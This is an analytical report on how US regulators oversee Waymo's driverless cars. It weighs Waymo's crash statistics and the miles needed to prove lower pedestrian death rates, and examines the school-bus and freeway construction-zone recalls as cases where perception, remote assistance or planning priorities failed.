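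The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving software. Companies certify their own vehicles, report certain crashes and recall vehicles with safety defects. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for the cars' planned paths, their predictions of other people's movements, an explanation of the decisions that led to each violation, and every relevant design change since March 2020. None of the twelve numbered requests mentions a reward, a cost function or a weight, although a full explanation of a decision might have to include one.

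States regulate where driverless cars may operate. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules California adopted in April 2026 let its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite the company running it for traffic violations. In November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they entered construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

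All of these authorities therefore examine conduct and safety management, but none routinely examines the objective. A rule about conduct has the practical advantage of applying equally to a hand-written formula and a neural network. But an inspector who sees only conduct may not discover that an objective permits some harm until that harm has happened.

### Crash figures for each group

Waymo publishes the most detailed road statistics. It counts all crashes during driverless operation, whoever was at fault, and compares them with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows how many fewer injury crashes it reports.

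| Injury crashes involving | 56.7 million miles | About 221 million miles, to March 2026 | 270 million miles, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% fewer | 93% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Cyclists | 82% fewer | 84% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclists | 82% fewer | 84% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first column comes from Waymo's summary of a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the second from Waymo's June 2026 update, and the third from Waymo (2026). The figures have stayed stable as the fleet has spread to new places, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

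The percentages do not show how certain the results are. Up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 47, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would be expected to have about 50. With so few crashes, the underlying average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of between about 82% and 99%. This range treats the human figure as exact, but analysts have to estimate how many crashes were never reported to the police.

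There is no equivalent figure for Waymo's passengers. Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, when no passenger can be injured, so a rate of passenger injuries per mile makes riding look safer than it is. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety criticised the company's figures, partly over empty cars. Waymo replied that its injury counts include everyone involved in the crash, and that an empty car can still hurt people outside it. This is a good answer for pedestrians and cyclists, but measuring the risk to passengers would require a rate per mile with someone on board.

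Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, whose researchers wrote the paper behind the first column. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because injured people and other drivers file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

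The insurance research was not fully independent either. Tilia Gode and Trent Victor co-wrote both the first insurance study and Waymo's crash paper, according to the references in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. Its results fit Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell especially sharply. But the mix of crash types cannot show whether the total number of crashes fell, and the reports still come from the companies.

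### How many miles would show that fewer pedestrians die

Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because they are rare. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. Driving N miles without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is below about 3/N.

NHTSA counted 7,314 pedestrian deaths on US roads in 2023. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the distance that Americans drive each year at about 3.2 trillion miles. That is one pedestrian death per 438 million miles, so the distance needed is

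N = 3 × 438 million ≈ 1.3 billion miles

A fleet would have to drive 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that its pedestrian death rate was below the national rate, and 2.6 billion to show that it was less than half the national rate. If one pedestrian died, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74, and the fleet would have to drive 2.1 billion miles to show even that its rate was below the national one.

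Waymo's 270 million miles are about a fifth of the smallest of these distances. Ordinary drivers would have a 54% chance of covering 270 million miles without killing a pedestrian, so a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of safety. In early 2026 the company's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in four cities. The remaining billion miles would take almost six years at that pace, and the software would change many times during those years.

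The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because robotaxis mostly drive in cities, where there are more pedestrians per mile than on rural highways. If human drivers on the same streets killed pedestrians at twice the national rate, half the distance would be enough. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so they can show an improvement much sooner. This is why Waymo's pedestrian injury figure is informative even though its record on pedestrian deaths is not yet.

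### Why a low crash rate does not identify the objective

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence about what their software maximises. Crashes also depend on where the company operates, how well the cars detect what is around them, how often remote staff help, and what emergency systems can override the planner. A car whose planning objective allows far too much risk could still have a good crash record if automatic emergency braking kept preventing collisions.

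If a developer removes the emergency brake or optimises the objective harder, the old crash record no longer applies, but the flaw in the objective remains. The release file should therefore state which safeguards the road results depended on.

Crash statistics also miss most of the interests that the objective should count. They leave out close passes, blocked crossings, frightened pedestrians and delayed ambulances. Even some collisions are hard to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that 43% of its vehicle collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and that nobody can currently estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such minor collisions.

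Different measures of the same cars can give very different results, as they did in Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles there than human drivers would have had. Atlanta's public schools also recorded the cars illegally passing stopped school buses six times. Nobody was hurt in those incidents, so they don't count as injury crashes.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

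In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo stopping for such a bus and then driving around its front, close to children who were getting off. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling, according to an email Topka sent the company on NHTSA's behalf (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo declined to suspend service near schools.

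The cars might have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, or wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do. They might also have got both right and still ranked driving on above waiting, which would be a fault in the objective or in a rule.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. The software then classified some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on.

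By this account, the cars gave too high a priority to keeping the way clear for emergency crews and bus drivers. That interest is reasonable, but keeping out of a bus's way should never outrank protecting the children around it. The features had existed before August without causing this behaviour, and the new predictions exposed the flaw. A company therefore has to retest the objective when it changes the predictions that feed into it, even if every weight stays the same.

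The remedy supports this reading, since Waymo wrote that the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The filing does not specify whether the engineers changed a weight, reordered some rules or added a special case. The difference matters because a new weight could also change how the car treats an ambulance, while a special case for school buses probably would not.

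Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

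The behavior looked much the same as in the autumn, but the immediate cause was different. A car told that no signals are active will drive on under almost any sensible objective, so changing the priority of waiting would not have prevented this violation. Better recognition or better-trained remote staff might have. A simple count of illegal passes does not separate the two causes.

Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was stopped. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often people commit this offence. The cars' record might look tolerable compared with that of average drivers, but it would look much worse against the British standard of a careful and competent driver, who waits for the bus.

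### What remains unknown from outside

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, and the January case shows that a later violation can have a different cause.

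The public cannot establish how many violations there were. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations related to the fault. The Austin district's count had reached 23 by January, according to Education Week (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's November filing marks the total as confidential. The counts differ partly because a camera can record a violation for which nobody issues a citation.

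Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation count is of little use without the number of buses the cars met, which NHTSA requested in its letter. By the 3/N rule, if the cars met 3,000 stopped school buses without passing one illegally, the violation rate would be below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A fleet this size could collect that evidence far faster than comparable evidence on pedestrian deaths.

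To find the cause of each violation, an investigator would need the car's logs and a way to replay them. The first replay would correct the car's information about the bus and its signals. If the car now waits, the fault was in perception or in the remote worker's answer. If it still drives on, the next replay would also correct its prediction of whether it would be in the way. If it drives on even then, the objective or a rule is at fault. The objective could still be at fault when the prediction was wrong, so the investigator should also check whether the car ought to have waited given the information and prediction it had at the time.

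Waymo's explanation for its second large recall of this kind does not separate wrong priorities from failures of perception. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gave two possible causes, joined by "and/or": the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or they did not recognise the construction zone. It is therefore unclear which cause mattered in any particular case. The update changed both the priorities and the perception, and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

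In November three cars entered another closed stretch of freeway, which led to California's ban. The update had changed several things at once, so outsiders could not tell from the recurrence which change had fallen short. Koopman, a safety engineer who has followed these cases, asks in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how many other faults the company has patched without a recall or a news story. If each patch had an entry in the release file giving the suspected cause and the replay that confirmed it, a regulator could check which explanation had failed before letting the cars back onto the freeway.
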